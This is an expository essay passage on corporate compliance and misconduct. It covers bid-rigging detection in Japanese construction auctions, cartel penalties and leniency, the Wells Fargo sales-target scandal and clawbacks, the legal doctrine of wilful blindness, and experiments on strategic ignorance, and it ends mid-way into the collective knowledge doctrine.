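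Kawai and Nakabayashi (2024), in *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, identified suspicious firms themselves instead of relying on prosecuted cases. They told some Japanese construction firms that their bids looked like bid-rigging, then tracked the firms' later bids.

Japan's ministry of land and infrastructure awards about 9,000 construction contracts a year by auction. Each firm submits a price and a proposal, which the ministry converts into a quality mark. The ministry then calculates

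score = quality ÷ price.

The highest score wins, provided that the price does not exceed a secret maximum, called the reserve price.

The first test for collusion uses auctions in which the top scores almost tie. If firms are competing, either firm could have won a near tie, so narrow winners and narrow losers should on average have bid the same price. Members of a cartel choose the winner in advance. Suppose they choose a firm with a quality mark of 120, which bids ¥80 million and so scores 1.5 quality points per million yen. A stronger firm with a mark of 150 can lose on purpose by bidding ¥101 million, for a score of just under 1.49. The scores almost tie, but the loser's price is 26 per cent higher. If narrow losers regularly bid higher prices than narrow winners, the firms are probably not competing.

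The second test compares the lowest bidder's score with the scores of firms that bid only slightly more. Under competition, these scores should be the same on average. But when a cartel chooses a strong firm to win, weaker members often bid just above its price, and their scores are much lower than the winner's.

Kawai and Nakabayashi applied the tests to Nippo, a paving company that the Japanese authorities had prosecuted for rigging bids for highway work. In ministry auctions before the investigation, narrow losers' prices were on average 3.7 per cent higher than the winner's. Afterwards the gap was 0.2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

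The researchers then tested just over 4,000 firms, and 1,143 failed at least one test. Some honest firms will fail by chance, so they inspected a chart for each firm and kept the 240 clearest cases. They put firms that often bid in the same auctions into 26 groups, matched similar groups in pairs, and chose one group from each pair at random. On 12 February 2019 they posted letters to the 107 firms in the chosen groups and sent none to the other 133.

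In the letters, the researchers explained the tests and compared each firm's bidding with Nippo's bidding before the investigation. They listed the auctions they had analysed and asked whether such tests could help the firm comply with antitrust law. The firms faced no publicity or imminent regulatory action, so they had a chance to investigate and stop any wrongdoing themselves.

The firms that received letters became harder to detect:

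| | Before the letters | After |
|---|---|---|
| First test: narrow losers' extra price, warned firms | 2.0 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| First test: same gap, other firms | 1.9 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| Second test: shortfall in score, warned firms | 3.0 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Second test: same shortfall, other firms | 2.4 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers repeated their calculation for each of the 704 ways their design could have assigned the letters. On the first test, the real result was more extreme than about 95 per cent of the alternatives. On the second, it was more extreme than only 72 per cent, which could easily be luck. With both tests combined, 6.4 per cent of the possible assignments gave a more extreme result, so the evidence falls slightly short of the usual 5 per cent standard.

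Prices should have fallen if the warned firms had started to compete, but winning bids stayed at about 95 per cent of the reserve price, and neither they nor the quality of winning proposals changed significantly. The clearest change was that losing firms more often bid above the reserve price, where they could not win. The ministry gives such bids the lowest quality mark or none, so they no longer produce the near ties on which the first test depends. The cartel can avoid near ties in this way without lowering the winner's price. Kawai and Nakabayashi therefore infer that the firms went on colluding and hid the evidence.

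This is the most plausible reading, though the evidence is limited. With only 13 pairs of groups, the experiment could have missed a modest fall in prices. It also did not directly test compliance programmes. The firms probably averaged between 55 and 80 employees, and the researchers did not compare those with strong programmes to those with weak ones. The study has not been peer reviewed, and Nakabayashi lists it as a working paper on his website.

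Even so, it is rare experimental evidence for the other harm Wils feared, that a firm which learns of its own offence will conceal it. An authority that combined several tests might still catch bidders who used the new tactic, because qualified firms that effectively stop bidding are a well-known sign of collusion.

Earlier studies found that firms reacted differently to public exposure. Dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange changed their price quotes immediately after newspapers reported possible collusion, and banks stopped understating an important interest rate after similar coverage. Private evidence seems to put less pressure on a firm, which can ignore a letter nobody else has seen. A summary of the Japanese project in KAKEN, a database of Japanese research grants, concludes that only strict punishment can secure compliance when the firm itself is involved. The experiment didn't test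 punishment, so this conclusion goes beyond the results. Kawai, Kono and Nakabayashi registered a second trial in *How Municipalities Respond to Evidence of Bid-Rigging* (2024) that sends such evidence to local governments, which have more reason to act on it because they pay the inflated prices.

### Would prison work better?

Like Wils, Stephan thinks a real threat of prison would deter managers who expect to have left by the time their company is fined. In 2008, for example, the European Commission fined the French glass maker Saint-Gobain €896 million, more than ten years after its cartel began. Profit-linked bonuses also tempt managers to collude. *Antitrust Corporate Governance and Compliance* adds that authorities detect few cartels and punish individuals lightly.

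The behaviour of international cartels suggests that their members fear prison. American prosecutors regularly obtain prison sentences for price-fixing, and after the lysine investigation became public in 1995, cartels began to avoid meeting in the United States. Some kept their activities secret from all their American staff. Stephan treats this avoidance as a sign that the penalties work. But the cartels, according to Kolasky, continued to fix the prices American customers paid and changed only where they met, so in those cases the threat of prison led to better concealment.

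Stephan's own table is also hard to interpret. In 12 of his 40 cartels, at least one employee went to prison in the United States, so the threat of prison did not prevent those cartels. It may have prevented others, which would not appear in the table.

Japan gives another reason for caution. Bid-rigging there already carries up to three years in prison, yet the firms in the experiment appear to have kept rigging bids. If a manager puts the chance of a three-year sentence at 2 per cent, the expected term is about three weeks. Many people would dread prison more than this average implies, but a longer sentence will not deter a manager who thinks the chance of prison is zero.

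Britain found it difficult to make the threat credible. By 2009 its cartel offence had led to only three convictions, all after plea bargains with American prosecutors. Four British Airways executives were awaiting trial at the time, and the airline promoted one of them before the trial, which collapsed in 2010. British prosecutors also had to prove that a defendant had acted dishonestly, a requirement Parliament later removed.

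Personal liability can also make a company less willing to report a cartel. Competition Policy International's *What Can Make Competition Compliance Programmes Really Effective* (2021) reports that businesses weigh the pros and cons before applying for leniency, and that the risks of personal liability for managers and of private damages claims strongly discourage them. Stephan's proposal therefore works best if managers can escape prison by helping to expose the cartel. He recognises this and recommends combining prison sentences with immunity for those who come forward first.

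### Leniency and rewards

Leniency programmes weaken the trust between cartel members. Members can destroy their notes and use code names, but each still knows enough to convict the others. The first firm to report gets immunity while the rest face heavy fines, so every member has to worry that another will report first.

Invented figures show why this is a threat even when each member is fairly loyal. If a cartel has five members and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that at least one does so is

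1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent.

Over ten years, the chance that at least one member confesses exceeds 90 per cent. In practice the members' decisions are not independent, because a member who suspects that a competitor is about to confess has a strong reason to confess first. But members who trust each other can hold out for a long time. A cartel in sorbates, a group of food preservatives, lasted from 1979 to 1996.

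The United States strengthened its leniency programme in 1993. A firm that met the conditions and came forward before an investigation began now received immunity automatically, as did all directors, officers and employees who cooperated. A firm could also qualify after an investigation had started. By 1999 the Justice Department was receiving about two applications a month, more than twenty times the earlier rate, and had used the information to obtain dozens of convictions. In Europe, Stephan notes, firms often applied only after the cartel had failed, which helped the authorities punish the cartel but was too late to end it.

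Kolasky argues that leniency makes compliance programmes more valuable, because a firm must detect its own cartel before it can be the first to report it. But senior managers usually have to approve the leniency application, and they may be the ones who run the cartel. The American conditions for leniency also exclude a firm that led the cartel. Roche might therefore not have qualified if it had confessed to the vitamins cartel in 1997, which would have given its executives less reason to do so.

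Rewards for individual whistleblowers can encourage employees to report cartels that their managers want to keep secret. An assistant who knows a competitor's code name could go straight to the authorities, without waiting for the company to confess, and the reward would partly compensate for the risk to the assistant's career. Britain followed South Korea in offering rewards for information about cartels, but had paid none when Stephan wrote in 2009. The US Justice Department announced its first antitrust whistleblower reward in January 2026, a payment of $1 million in a case involving EBLOCK, an online vehicle auction company. One payment is little evidence of whether rewards deter cartels, but it gives employees who know about one a reason to report it.

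## Pay, targets and the cost of compliance

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, forbade its branch staff to open accounts without the customer's consent, but it also ranked, paid and promoted them by how many accounts they opened. Many broke the rule. Junior employees committed most of the misconduct, unlike in a typical cartel, and the bank's own investigators did not think its senior managers wanted it. The bank trained staff in sales ethics and fired thousands of offenders, but it kept its sales targets until 2016.

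### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), prepared by the bank's independent directors with help from a law firm, describes the system. The retail division set sales goals that generally rose every year. Insiders called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Managers received frequent sales rankings, and some phoned their branches several times a day. Every January the targets went up for a special campaign. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume lined up while other managers ran past them to report their sales at a whiteboard. Since each year's total included accounts that customers never used, staff had to open even more accounts the next year to show growth.

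The bonuses were small. In early 2012 a banker who made about 11 qualifying sales a day could earn $500 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Those two sales a day added up to roughly 125 a quarter, so the extra $300 came to about $2.40 a sale. Few people would risk their job for that, but a banker who missed the goals risked a poor review, humiliation in front of colleagues and sometimes dismissal.

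The investigators read 1,341 files on employees who had left over sales misconduct. Most had admitted it, and they often blamed sales pressure but rarely mentioned bonuses. The files were not a random sample, and an employee facing dismissal has reason to blame the boss rather than admit to wanting money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that both sales pressure and bonuses were motives.

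The bank did check the quality of sales, but some employees got around its checks. It tracked how many new accounts received a deposit, and according to one file, a banker got credit for an account only if it held $100. Some employees therefore moved money from a customer's existing account into an unauthorised one just long enough to get the credit. Others entered false telephone numbers so that the bank could not survey the customers.

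According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016), the bank's own analysis found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card accounts that customers might not have authorised. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. Dodd Frank Update's *OCC terminates 2016 Wells Fargo consent order over illegal sales practices* (2024) puts the eventual count at more than 3 million.

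The accounts in the bank's analysis brought in about $2.4 million in fees, while the CFPB (2016) announced penalties of $185 million. Preventing the misconduct was plainly in the bank's interest, but the division's leaders feared that prevention would reduce genuine sales, and training and dismissals cost little by comparison. Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the goals, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. According to one witness, the head of the division, Carrie Tolstedt, was "scared to death" that ending the January campaign would hurt sales for the whole year.

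### What senior managers and the board knew

An internal investigator wrote in 2004 that cases of staff manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. The problem kept growing. In late 2013, after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the bank's sales practices, the chief executive, John Stumpf, asked how many people it was firing over them. The answer was about 1,000 a year, or 1 per cent of the division's staff. Raphaelson found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. Stumpf and Tolstedt took it as good news because it seemed to mean that 99 per cent were behaving properly, but it covered only the people the bank had caught.

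The board learned the figures much later:

| Date | Who received the information | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | Board and its risk committee | Sales practices were a "noteworthy risk" |
| May 2015 | Risk committee | 230 dismissals, though it had asked for the division's total |
| October 2015 | Full board | A presentation by Tolstedt that many directors thought played down the problem |
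| May 2016 | Audit committee | 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015 |
| September 2016 | Full board | About 5,300 dismissals since January 2011 |

The risk committee did not get the total in 2015 partly because the division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, had challenged the data. She answered mainly to Tolstedt, whose sales methods she was supposed to question. The bank's chief risk officer depended on her for information and had little authority over the division. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal regulator of national banks, also criticised the bank's auditors, who it said had never looked at sales practices across the whole bank (OCC, 2016).

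There is some reason to doubt the directors' account of their own part in this. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) notes that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote, had recommended voting against all four directors who led the investigation. These directors had an interest in showing that managers had misled them. The report also lacks Tolstedt's side, because she declined to be interviewed on her lawyers' advice. But the directors did criticise the board for accepting vague assurances and for not pressing Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt.

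### Why executives may spend too little

At Wells Fargo, managers could easily see the sales they might lose, but the benefits of prevention were distant and uncertain. Armour, Gordon and Min argue in *Taking Compliance Seriously* that share-based pay makes this a general problem, because a compliance programme is a long-term investment and executives paid in shares care about the share price only until they sell.

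To illustrate, suppose a firm has a 4 per cent chance each year of a $100 million penalty. A programme that costs $12 million at the start would halve that chance, saving an average of $2 million a year.

| | Cost | Expected saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm over ten years | $12 million | $20 million | Gain of $8 million |
| The first three years only | $12 million | $6 million | Loss of $6 million |

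An executive who owns 1 per cent of the shares loses $60,000 by approving the programme if she sells them after three years, but gains $80,000 if she keeps them for ten. The programme is still profitable for the firm when later savings are discounted, since at 5 per cent a year the ten-year saving is worth about $15 million today.

Firms disclose little or nothing about their compliance work, so investors find it hard to value. If investors could see the programme and value it correctly, the share price after three years would include the $14 million the firm still expected to save. The executive would then gain too, and this conflict would disappear.

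An executive could solve this by telling investors about the programme, but Armour, Gordon and Min argue that she may prefer not to, because the news can reveal how risky the firm is. Suppose investors believe the firm has a 1 per cent chance of the penalty each year, as is typical in its industry, and so expect it to pay $10 million in penalties over ten years. If it announces a $12 million programme, they may work out that only a much riskier firm would need one. Even with the programme, its chance of a penalty is 2 per cent a year, so investors now expect it to pay $20 million. The share price falls, although the firm is more valuable with the programme than without it. An executive who plans to sell her shares soon does better with a small, cosmetic programme that attracts no attention.

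The board is supposed to correct such behaviour, but companies increasingly pay directors in shares as well. Directors' legal duty to oversee compliance adds little pressure, since they are liable only for failures that amount to bad faith.

The argument explains why executives might spend too little on compliance, but not how many do. The lack of disclosure that causes the problem also makes it hard to measure. Wells Fargo is an imperfect example because Stumpf had a great deal to lose from a scandal that came late. He ran the bank for nine years and eventually lost about $69 million in share awards and other incentive pay. He failed to act because he believed that almost all his staff were honest, and paying him over a longer period would not have corrected that belief.

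### Programmes modelled on criminal law

Some critics think that a well-funded programme can also encourage misconduct. *The Criminalization of Compliance* (Haugh, 2017) argues that firms design their programmes to satisfy prosecutors and so copy the criminal law's prohibitions, surveillance and punishment, along with its faults. Employees face vague and overlapping rules, intrusive monitoring and inconsistent discipline, and they stop regarding the programme as legitimate.

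Haugh thinks this matters because most people who commit corporate crimes want to keep seeing themselves as good people, so they need an excuse before they break a rule. An employee who has seen the firm protect a high earner, for example, can tell himself that the rules are only for show. Haugh concludes that a programme modelled on criminal law gives employees more of these excuses, and so helps cause the misconduct it is meant to prevent.

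His main example is the chip maker Intel. Its lawyers searched employees' files without warning, starting with those of senior managers. If they found a problem, outside lawyers cross-examined the executive responsible in front of colleagues. In 2001 the *Harvard Business Review* presented the programme as a model. Eight years later New York's attorney general sued Intel for anticompetitive conduct and quoted emails in which executives asked colleagues to delete messages after reading them. The complaint alleged that the programme had taught executives "cover-up, rather than compliance". No court ruled on that allegation because Intel settled, paying $6.5 million without having to change its business practices.

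The evidence for Haugh's claim is fairly weak. He draws on decades of research into how offenders justify what they do, but the fact that offenders make excuses does not show that one kind of programme produces more excuses than another. Researchers would have to compare similar employees under different kinds of programme to show that. The Intel emails do not help much either, because they reveal little about how the executives justified their conduct to themselves. They do suggest that the executives had learned what investigators look for, the danger Wils saw in mock dawn raids.

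The Wells Fargo files are also ambiguous. An employee who said that sales pressure made him open a false account may have been giving the real cause, the kind of excuse Haugh describes, or both.

In *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, Martinez (2026) makes the related argument that programmes built around the priorities of enforcement agencies accept a certain amount of misconduct. She cites behavioural ethics research suggesting that small violations can lead to larger ones. Raphaelson told a Wells Fargo risk committee in 2012 that sales of unsuitable products were within "acceptable tolerance rates". Allegations of sales misconduct kept rising for another year, though the sales targets alone may explain this.

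### Changing targets, deferring pay and taking it back

The most direct remedy is to remove the target. Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals in its branches on 1 October 2016, raised the fixed share of pay, and based bonuses on customer service. Its earlier records suggest that easing sales pressure helps, although they cannot separate that effect from the effect of closer monitoring. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell to 958 by early 2016. The growth in sales goals had slowed from 2013, and the bank had also begun to monitor sales more closely.

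Other remedies leave the incentives in place but delay executives' pay (deferral) or take it back after they have received it (clawbacks). Wells Fargo used both, and its forfeitures, clawbacks and other pay cuts came to more than $180 million, most of it pay that executives had not yet collected. Tolstedt, for instance, lost unvested shares worth $19 million and options worth about $47 million. The bank also took back $28 million that it had already paid Stumpf.

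Cancelling an award is much easier than recovering money. Bhagat and Elson (2021), in *Why Executive Compensation Clawbacks Don't Work*, warn that a clawback can be almost impossible to enforce once an executive has cashed in and left. They propose that executives wait until six to twelve months after leaving to cash in their share awards. In the invented example above, that wait is too short. An executive who left after three years and waited another year would see $8 million of savings for a cost of $12 million. She would have to hold her shares for more than six years to gain from the programme.

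The US clawback rule is narrower, applying when a company has to correct its published financial statements. In *The SEC's Compensation Clawback Loophole*, Walker (2023) notes that the rule leaves out shares and options that executives earn simply by staying for a set time, and he expects companies to shift pay towards these. The rule would probably have been little use at Wells Fargo, because the suspect customer accounts barely changed even the sales figures that the bank reported to investors. Removing them would have lowered its average of about six products per customer by at most 0.04.

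Armour, Gordon and Min propose a clawback for directors too. Directors would be liable for a wider range of compliance failures, but could lose only a proportionate part of their share-based pay. The limit is meant to keep boards from spending too much on compliance out of fear.

How much any of these measures reduces misconduct is uncertain. Wells Fargo clawed back pay after the scandal, so its case cannot show whether the threat of a clawback would have prevented it. According to a 2011 Cato Institute article, long-term pay can deter misconduct that comes to light only later, but schemes short of the most extreme would probably bring little benefit. The article also cited a report that managers could already buy insurance against clawbacks, which would remove much of the deterrent.

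Both remedies may also give managers a reason to hide bad news. Suppose an executive with $2 million of deferred pay discovers misconduct in her division. If she reports it, she loses the money. If she says nothing and there is a 30 per cent chance that the misconduct comes out before she is paid, her expected loss is $600,000. A longer deferral raises that chance, but she still expects to lose less by staying silent unless discovery is certain or brings a further penalty.

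A firm can reduce this problem by letting managers who report misconduct keep most of their pay, much as leniency protects a cartel member who confesses. In this example, the executive would have to keep more than $1.4 million to be better off reporting. When Wells Fargo's board decided whom to punish, it similarly treated senior managers more favourably if they had made a reasonable effort to challenge the sales goals or raise concerns about them. But those managers could not have known they would be treated this way when they spoke up, and Tolstedt had told one of them, Lisa Stevens, to stop discussing the matter with the chief risk officer.

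## Wilful blindness: why people avoid knowing, and how the law treats it

An executive who would lose deferred pay by reporting misconduct is better off if she never learns of it. Ignorance may also keep her out of prison, because many crimes require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew certain facts. Courts have responded with the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a person can count as knowing a fact if she believes it is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it.

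### The legal test

The classic example, from English law, is an innkeeper who stays out of his own back room so that he won't see the gambling he believes is going on there. The leading American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jewell had driven into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. He testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. The jury could have found either that he was lying or that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to suspect what was in it, and avoided finding out so that he could deny responsibility. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him in either case, and the appeals court agreed.

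The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not certain of. It also feared that drug couriers would exploit any other rule, since many can truthfully say they never confirmed what they were carrying.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented. He pointed out that the trial judge had not told the jury that it could convict Jewell only if he thought it likely that the car contained drugs. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother gives him a wrapped package. The child may choose to take it home without finding out what is inside, but he does nothing wrong unless he knows of facts that make drugs likely. Kennedy added that the judge had not told the jury to acquit Jewell if he really believed there were no drugs in the car.

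Kennedy preferred the rule in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted for states to adopt. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. He need not have avoided learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now combines the two approaches by requiring both that the defendant was aware of a high probability and that he deliberately avoided the truth. The jury may not convict someone who was merely careless or foolish.

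Not every state has such a rule. Missouri based its criminal code on the Model Penal Code but left out the clause on high probability, so in *State v. Nations*, which Open Casebook reprints, a Missouri court read "knowingly" as requiring actual knowledge.

In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the US Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness that federal courts now use. Pentalpha, a manufacturer in Hong Kong, had agreed to supply deep fryers to an American company. It bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer had been made for a foreign market, so it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He failed to find SEB's patent and cleared the design. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, held US patents himself and knew that goods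 for foreign markets usually lack the markings.

In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind to a fact if:

1. he believes there is a high probability that the fact exists, and
2. he takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The justices thought this test too weak, because a known risk may be small and indifference takes no effort. But they upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, because they could think of no reason for Sham to mislead his own lawyer except so he could deny knowledge later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, this was the first time the Court had accepted wilful blindness in place of actual knowledge. The case was civil, but the ruling could apply to every federal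 crime that requires knowledge.

### An executive who declines a report

Suppose that a company must send its regulator a yearly statement of its emissions, and that signing one is a crime if the signatory knows the figures are false. An auditor tells the head of a division that he has finished a report on the readings. She asks him to send it to the lawyers and not to her, and then she signs. Staff had in fact altered the readings. Her guilt depends on what she believed at the time:

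| What she believed and did | Her state of mind |
|---|---|
| She was aware that staff had altered the readings | Knowledge |
| She thought it highly probable, and declined the report so that she would not find out | Wilful blindness |
| She saw a substantial risk that the figures were false, had no good reason to take it, and signed anyway | Recklessness |
| She was unaware of the risk, though a reasonable manager would have seen it | Negligence |

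She has committed the crime only in the first two cases. If she actually believed the figures were right, perhaps because an engineer she trusted had told her so, she did not know they were false, even if her belief was unreasonable.

Prosecutors may find this hard to prove. They must show what she believed about these particular readings, and a vague sense that something was wrong at the factory would probably not be enough. They must also show why she declined the report. She may have done so because she receives two hundred reports a week, or because her lawyers advised her to let them handle it.

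An executive who wants to stay ignorant takes a greater legal risk by asking not to see a report than by leaving it unopened. Before *Global-Tech*, some appeals courts accepted an intentional failure to investigate as wilful blindness. Her lawyer could now argue that leaving an email unread is not the deliberate action that *Global-Tech* requires.

Even if she was wilfully blind, prosecutors would still have to prove the rest of the offence, including that she signed the statement. Appeals courts have also stopped trial judges from using the doctrine too freely. In a judgment printed in the Environmental Law Reporter (1985), Kennedy reversed the convictions of the scrap metal company Pacific Hide & Fur Depot and one individual for breaking a law on toxic substances. He ruled that the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on wilful blindness.

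### Is contrived ignorance as bad as knowledge?

The philosopher David Luban, in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox has decided to do something wrong and arranges his ignorance as a defence in case someone catches him. For example, two managers might both be willing to sell a drug whatever its dangers. One sells it after reading the trial results, and the other sells it after making sure he never sees them. The second manager is just as willing to harm patients and has also planned how to escape punishment, so it is hard to see why he should receive a lighter sentence.

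A manager who behaves like an ostrich avoids the facts because she is afraid of what she would have to do if she knew them. She might have stopped the sale if someone had shown her the results. Unlike the manager who read them and went ahead with the sale, she has not shown that she would knowingly endanger patients.

Some legal theorists therefore argue that wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge only if the person would have done the same thing with full knowledge, a condition described in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025). The distinction is morally sensible but hard for a court to apply, because every defendant can claim that she would have stopped had she known. Her avoidance may even support the claim, since someone who would have gone ahead regardless has little reason to avoid the facts, except to protect herself from blame.

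Alexander Sarch, a legal philosopher, argues in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that only some wilfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know, depending on how seriously they have failed in a duty to inform themselves. This test suits an executive better than asking what she would have done had she known, because a court can establish that it was her job to check the figures, that checking would have taken ten minutes, and that many people would suffer if they were wrong. But a person can fail badly in a duty to find out without being willing to cause harm knowingly, and the law has traditionally treated such failures as recklessness or negligence.

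Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented again in *Global-Tech*. He doubted that a lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying in the witness box is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He also argued that when a statute requires knowledge, judges should not replace it with a different state of mind, even an equally culpable one. This is a strong argument against judges extending the law by themselves, but a legislature can meet it by defining knowledge as the *Model Penal Code* does.

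### Experiments on strategic ignorance

Psychologists and economists have studied how often people avoid information that would oblige them to act less selfishly, which they call strategic ignorance. The standard experiment comes from Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, published in 2007. One participant chooses between options A and B, which determine the pay of both that participant and a stranger. A coin toss has already settled which of two sets of payments applies:

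| Option | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Chooser $6, stranger $1 | Chooser $6, stranger $5 |
| B | Chooser $5, stranger $5 | Chooser $5, stranger $1 |

The chooser always earns a dollar more from option A. In one version, the researchers told choosers that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, and 74 per cent gave up the dollar to choose the fair option. In another, choosers saw their own payments but had to click a button to see the stranger's. Clicking was free, but 44 per cent didn't do it. In this version, only 37 per cent chose the fair option when interests conflicted.

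Some people might have skipped the button out of laziness or impatience. To test this, Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced it with two folders, one that showed the stranger's payments and one that hid them. Participants had to open one or the other, so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The researchers also arranged the payments so that even they could not tell who had chosen what. Just over half of the participants still chose the folder that hid the payments, and all who did so took the larger sum. The experiment was tiny, with only 27 of the 54 students making decisions, but its results were similar to those of the experiment with the button.

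Linh Vu and colleagues then pooled experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants in all, in *Ignorance by Choice* (2023). The average effect was much smaller than in the first two studies:

| | Fair choices when told the payments | Fair choices when free to stay ignorant | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 74 per cent | 37 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Larson and Capra | 78 per cent | 22 per cent | 53 per cent |
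| *Ignorance by Choice* | 55 per cent | 39 per cent | 40 per cent |

Vu also looked for evidence that the ignorance was deliberate. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, she reports that people who chose to see the information were 7 percentage points more likely to be fair than people who were given it without a choice. If participants had missed the information only through distraction or confusion, the two groups should have behaved alike.

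Her figures also give a rough idea of how many people behave like Luban's ostriches. Of every 100 people free to choose whether to look, 60 do, and about 37 of those (62 per cent) are fair. If all 100 knew the payments, about 55 would be fair. So about 18 of the 40 who don't look would probably be fair if someone told them, while the other 22 would take the extra dollar anyway. If wilfully blind executives are similarly mixed, a rule that treats them all as if they knew is too harsh on many of them.

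Some participants seem to value their ignorance. The British Psychological Society notes that in some of the studies, 20 to 40 per cent said they would pay to stay ignorant. But the rate of ignorance ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across the 14 published studies compared in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025). Far fewer people stay ignorant when the information is shown by default and they have to choose to hide it. Inattention may also explain a sizeable share of the cases. A firm might therefore reduce ignorance by sending bad news to executives automatically unless they ask not to receive it.

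### Delegation and blame

People can also distance themselves from a selfish decision by paying someone else to make it. In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly either divided money between themselves and a recipient or hired an agent to do it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Someone who hires agents repeatedly does not have to ask for a selfish division, because he can stop hiring agents who give too much away. A chief executive can similarly replace managers who miss their targets without asking how the others meet theirs.

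Ignorance can also reduce punishment. In Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, a third person saw the decision and the payments and could then punish the chooser. These third parties punished choosers less for an unfair result if they had stayed ignorant than if they had looked and then chosen it. But when the result was fair, they punished ignorant choosers more than those who had looked, so they evidently disapproved of the ignorance itself.

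Kirfel and colleagues similarly report that people blame a wilfully ignorant person less than one who knew but more than one who was ignorant by accident. In one study, participants read about a chief executive who launched a product without knowing it was harmful. If he had chosen not to find out, they thought it more likely that he would have launched it even had he known. Most people therefore seem to disagree with the *Jewell* majority that wilful ignorance and knowledge are equally culpable, and an executive who expects to be blamed less for harm she didn't know about has a reason to stay ignorant.

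These experiments cannot show how often executives avoid knowing about crimes. As Big Think points out, the participants in the pooled studies came overwhelmingly from Europe and the United States, and they made single decisions in a laboratory. They were choosing whether to share a few dollars, and keeping the money would not have been a crime. They also had no professional duty to find out. The information was free, clear and one click away, while an executive may need a costly investigation to learn whether a subsidiary pays bribes, and the answer may still be ambiguous.

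An executive with a large bonus at stake has more to gain from ignorance than a student with a dollar at stake in an experiment, and her firm may also have financial reasons not to investigate. But she works with auditors and colleagues who may tell her what she would rather not hear. The experiments show that ordinary people avoid inconvenient facts even when nobody is pressing them to, so it would be surprising if executives never did.

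### How organisations keep people ignorant

Executives can remain ignorant of a problem even when no one has asked for information to be kept from them. General Motors installed a faulty ignition switch in millions of cars. The key could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company's victim compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, described in a 2014 report to its board how the company took more than a decade to recall the cars.

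Different people knew different parts of the problem. Engineers who dealt with complaints about stalling considered it an inconvenience to customers, not a safety defect. The airbag investigators did not understand that a slipped key would switch the airbags off. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper linked the slipped key to the airbag failure in a crash report, and a copy reached the company's files, but the investigators did not act on it for years.

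The company's habits also meant that employees put few warnings in writing. Valukas found that some took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to. A 2008 company presentation advised staff to avoid the word "defect" and write instead that a part "does not perform to design". Companies have a legitimate reason to discourage careless or exaggerated language, because plaintiffs may quote it in court. But a manager who reads that a part does not perform to design has less reason to worry than one who reads that it is dangerous.

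Warnings can also disappear as managers summarise reports for their superiors. Suppose a report passes through four managers, each of whom shortens it, and each has a 70 per cent chance of keeping a particular warning. The chance that the warning reaches the top is

0.7⁴ = 24 per cent.

Each manager may have good reasons for cutting it, such as lack of space or doubt about the evidence. If each also prefers to send good news, the chance falls further.

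Senior people can stay ignorant by not asking questions. When the chief executive of Wells Fargo saw the dismissal figures, for example, he could have asked how many offenders the bank had failed to catch. He may have missed that question without suspecting anything, and if so, he was not wilfully blind.

This limits the doctrine's usefulness in large companies. An executive who reads only reassuring summaries does not believe there is a high probability of a crime. Even if she encouraged the habits that produce such summaries, prosecutors would struggle to show that she did so to avoid learning a particular fact.

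### Adding up what employees know

When knowledge is split among employees, some courts have treated the company as knowing all of it. This is the collective knowledge doctrine, and its best-known case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court in Boston decided in 1987. US banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports.

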